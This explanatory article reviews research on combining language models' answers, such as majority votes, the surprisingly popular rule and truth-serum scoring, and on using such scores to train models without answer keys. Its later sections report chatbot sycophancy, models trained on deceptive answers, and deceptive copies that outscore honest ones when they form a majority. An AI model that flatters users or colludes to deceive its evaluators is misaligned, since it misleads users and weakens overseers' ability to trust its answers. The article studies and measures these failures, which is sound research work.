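The proof for the surprisingly popular rule requires signals to be independent within each possible world. Language models learn from overlapping text, so a myth common online can mislead all of them.

Majority votes are less accurate when models share errors. Suppose five models are each wrong on 20% of questions. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 5.8% of the time. But if half of each model's errors come from misconceptions that all five share, the majority is wrong 11% of the time, and adding more models of the same kind can't bring this below 10%. The surprisingly popular rule can't correct the shared errors either, because no model votes for the right answer, and an answer without votes can't be more popular than predicted.

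In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of combining answers, including the surprisingly popular rule, on five open models from three families. They asked each model yes-or-no or true-or-false questions 25 times at each of two randomness settings, and also asked what percentage of language models would say yes. None of the five methods consistently did better than a single answer. The table shows accuracy on 100 factual questions from the BoolQ benchmark.

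| Model | Single answer | Most common of 25 answers | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1% | 61.0% | 60.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.0% | 79.9% | 80.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.1% | 80.0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8% | 77.0% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9% | 69.9% | 72.1% |

The rule's accuracy was never much more than two percentage points away from that of the most common answer, which is well within the margin of error for 100 questions. Asking one model 25 times is not like asking 25 people. Adjusting the randomness setting changed a model's most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

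On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, the surprisingly popular answer was usually wrong. Picking the opposite answer would have been right 80% of the time. According to an appendix, choosing the surprisingly popular answer made large gains on these questions, but the appendix's results for individual models show that it was right on only 8% to 29% of them. The exam's makers had kept questions that leading models got wrong, which partly explains the low scores. Newer models do much better on the exam, but they may still share their remaining mistakes. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable.

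They also tested whether models agree when there is no correct answer. They showed each model 10,000 strings of random characters and told it to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models still agreed more than chance would predict, by as much as 0.35 on the scale described above. Shared knowledge can't explain this, so the models must also tend to choose answers in similar ways.

The models were better at predicting what other models would say than at finding the truth. This is a problem for methods that treat good prediction of others as a sign of knowledge, because a model that makes a common mistake can predict that others will make it too. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* (2026), which appears to be a later version of the paper, suggests using agreement between models as a warning that a question may need outside checking.

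Agreement can still be useful when models make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used a panel of models to choose among 12 answers that a single model had written to each problem. In the best case, the panel's accuracy was 56.7%, compared with 36.7% for choosing that model's most common answer. The paper attributes the gain to the weak correlation between the models' errors. The benefit therefore depends on whether some models have evidence or reasoning that others lack, which a developer can check only on questions with known answers.

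### When the reliable models agree

The surprisingly popular rule can fail even when models' errors are independent. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) give an example with four models, two that are always right and two that guess at random between two options. The analyst works out from past answers how often each model's choice matches each of the others', instead of asking the models for predictions.

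Suppose the two reliable models choose A and the two guessers choose B. Each reliable model's answer implies that the other will certainly choose A, while the guessers' answers don't help predict any other model's answer. The agreement between the reliable models raises the expected vote for A to 2.33 out of four. A gets only two votes, fewer than expected, so the rule wrongly selects B.

Their alternative, inverse surprising popularity, calculates the number of votes the analyst would have expected an answer to get if every model had given the opposite answer. For A this is 1.67, and A got two votes, so the method selects A. In a simulation with four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, the surprisingly popular rule got 79.9% of two-option questions right, majority vote 85.1% and the inverse method 90.5%.

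This does not contradict the results on state capitals. The rule helps when a wrong answer has some built-in appeal, as Philadelphia does. Ai and colleagues assume that no wrong answer has this appeal, because they shuffle the order of the options and treat the models' errors as independent. Under that assumption, the rule corrects for a bias that doesn't exist.

They also tested their method on UltraFeedback, a collection of preferences between AI responses. With four of the stronger models, the inverse method matched 73.3% of the preference labels and the majority matched 72.2%. This is one of the few tests of such methods on preference data, but the labels come from GPT-4's ratings, not from people. The percentages therefore measure agreement with GPT-4, and a model that preferred a shorter answer for good reasons would be marked wrong if GPT-4 rated the longer one higher.

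### Scoring an answer by what it reveals about other answers

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score full written answers instead of votes. They use a separate model, which they call the expert, to predict one participant's answer before and after it reads another's. The second participant's score is

ln P(first answer, given the second) − ln P(first answer).

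If reading the second answer raises the probability of the first from 20% to 40%, the score is ln 2, or 0.69. The idea, as in Kong and colleagues' ranking method, is that better reasoners can predict the answers of weaker ones, so an informative answer should help the expert predict the other answers.

The team trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, without showing it any correct answers, and this restored most of the lost accuracy. The expert had only 135 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, compared with 8 billion in the model it was helping to train. A small expert can even be an advantage because it can't solve the problems itself, so it relies more on the answers it reads, and a misleading answer harms its predictions more.

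The method's success varied greatly by subject. Qiu and colleagues found that average scores correlated with average accuracy at about 0.8 in mathematics and biology. The correlation was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. An informed minority may be hard to find in such subjects if popular misconceptions help the expert predict other answers.

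Majorities can also distort the scores. In one test, the researchers gave four copies of a model the same questions and told some of them to deceive. When at least half were deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter expert scored the deceptive answers higher than the honest ones. A much smaller expert usually still gave the honest answers higher scores. Qiu and colleagues leave protection against collusion to future work.

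The score can't separate evidence from taste any better than the surprisingly popular rule can. In the earlier exam example, 60% of people preferred a blunt reply and 40% a gentle one, and everyone had thought beforehand that the share for bluntness was equally likely to be 60% or 90%. An ideal expert with the same expectations would give "gentle" an average score of about +0.05 and "blunt" about −0.03. The higher score makes "gentle" correct only if people's answers rest on evidence rather than taste.

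Qiu and colleagues suggest in their slides that a mixed group of models and people could ensure that human preferences are represented. But the developer would still have to decide which differences in score reflect knowledge.

### Using the truth serum to train a model

A chatbot is sycophantic if it tells users what they seem to want to hear instead of the answer it would otherwise give. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy used the truth serum to train a small open model, SmolLM3-3B, not to do this. They wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions, each with a user's stated opinion about the answer.

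For each training question, the model writes 64 responses, each containing an answer and a prediction of the percentage of people who would say "true". Without using the correct answer, the serum scores each response against all 64, including itself, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.

Suppose a user wrongly insists that a statement is true. Of 64 responses, 40 agree and 24 (37.5%) say "false". If the typical prediction for "false" is 30%, that answer is more common than predicted and scores ln(37.5/30) = 0.22, while "true" scores ln(62.5/70) = −0.11. Training then pushes the model away from the user's opinion. But if the typical prediction is 50%, "true" scores 0.22 and "false" scores −0.29, so training makes the model more sycophantic. The part of the score that rewards accurate predictions is meant to prevent this.

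The researchers tested the model on 100 questions they had kept out of training. Adding the user's opinion changed the model's answer on 23% of them before training and on 4% afterwards. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%, and accuracy without it fell by two percentage points.

The team also tried parts of the score, a reward for correct answers, and three other mechanisms that score people against their peers. The table shows the change in percentage points after training with each reward.

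| Reward | Answers that change under pressure | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Truth serum | −19.0 | +13 |
| Serum's prediction score only | −13.6 | +11 |
| Serum's information score only | +24.5 | −29 |
| Correct answers | −18.0 | +17 |
| Peer truth serum | −15.0 | +14 |
| Robust truth serum | +11.3 | −13 |
| Randomised robust truth serum | +0.2 | −5 |

The peer truth serum doesn't require predictions. It rewards a response for matching another one, and the reward is larger if the model has seldom given that answer before. The two robust versions have stronger theoretical guarantees for small groups, but they don't give extra reward for rarer answers, and neither reduced sycophancy. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the extra reward for rarity is what reduces sycophancy. They also note that the robust versions may have failed because they compare each response with only two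 others, which makes the reward much noisier.

The prediction score is also a problem for their conjecture, because on its own it produced most of the improvement even though it doesn't depend on which answer a response gives. The instructions may have contributed, since they told the model it would earn more for answers that were more common than expected.

The benefit also varied between models. On the true-or-false questions, the serum clearly helped SmolLM3-3B, helped one of four other models less, and barely changed the other three. The researchers ran each experiment only once. A simpler method, which trained the model on the correct answers with made-up user opinions attached, reduced the share of changed answers to 1% using about one-eightieth of the computation. That method requires the correct answers, so the serum is most attractive when nobody has them.

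### A reward for the model's own belief

All 64 responses come from the same model, so none draws on knowledge the others lack, as a Harrisburg expert's answer would. They differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. In the theory that Mytsyk and colleagues use, each response's signal is a random draw from the model's own belief, meaning the mix of answers it would give without pressure to agree with the user. The reward pushes the model back towards that belief and away from the user's.

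Accuracy rose in the experiment because the model already tended to give the right answer when nobody pressured it. If it had believed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, the same reward would have taught it to keep saying so to a user who correctly objected. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that the reward would preserve such an error. They also prove that a group of responses could receive just as much reward if each one stated the opposite of the belief behind it. They rely on the model being mostly honest at the start of training to prevent this.

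Training has a different goal for questions about values. A chatbot should not change its answer when a user wrongly says that a medicine is safe, but it usually should when a user says that they prefer blunt feedback. A test that counts every changed answer as sycophancy would give a perfect score to a model that ignored what its users wanted.

Some of the conversations were closer to values. In these, the model took a side in a debate and a user repeatedly disagreed. All five models got better at holding their position across all the conversations, which also covered stereotypes and false assumptions. But the debates had no answer key, so the test checked only whether a model kept giving its first answer. A model trained this way might defend a reasonable minority position under pressure, or it might repeat whatever opinion it picked up from its training data.
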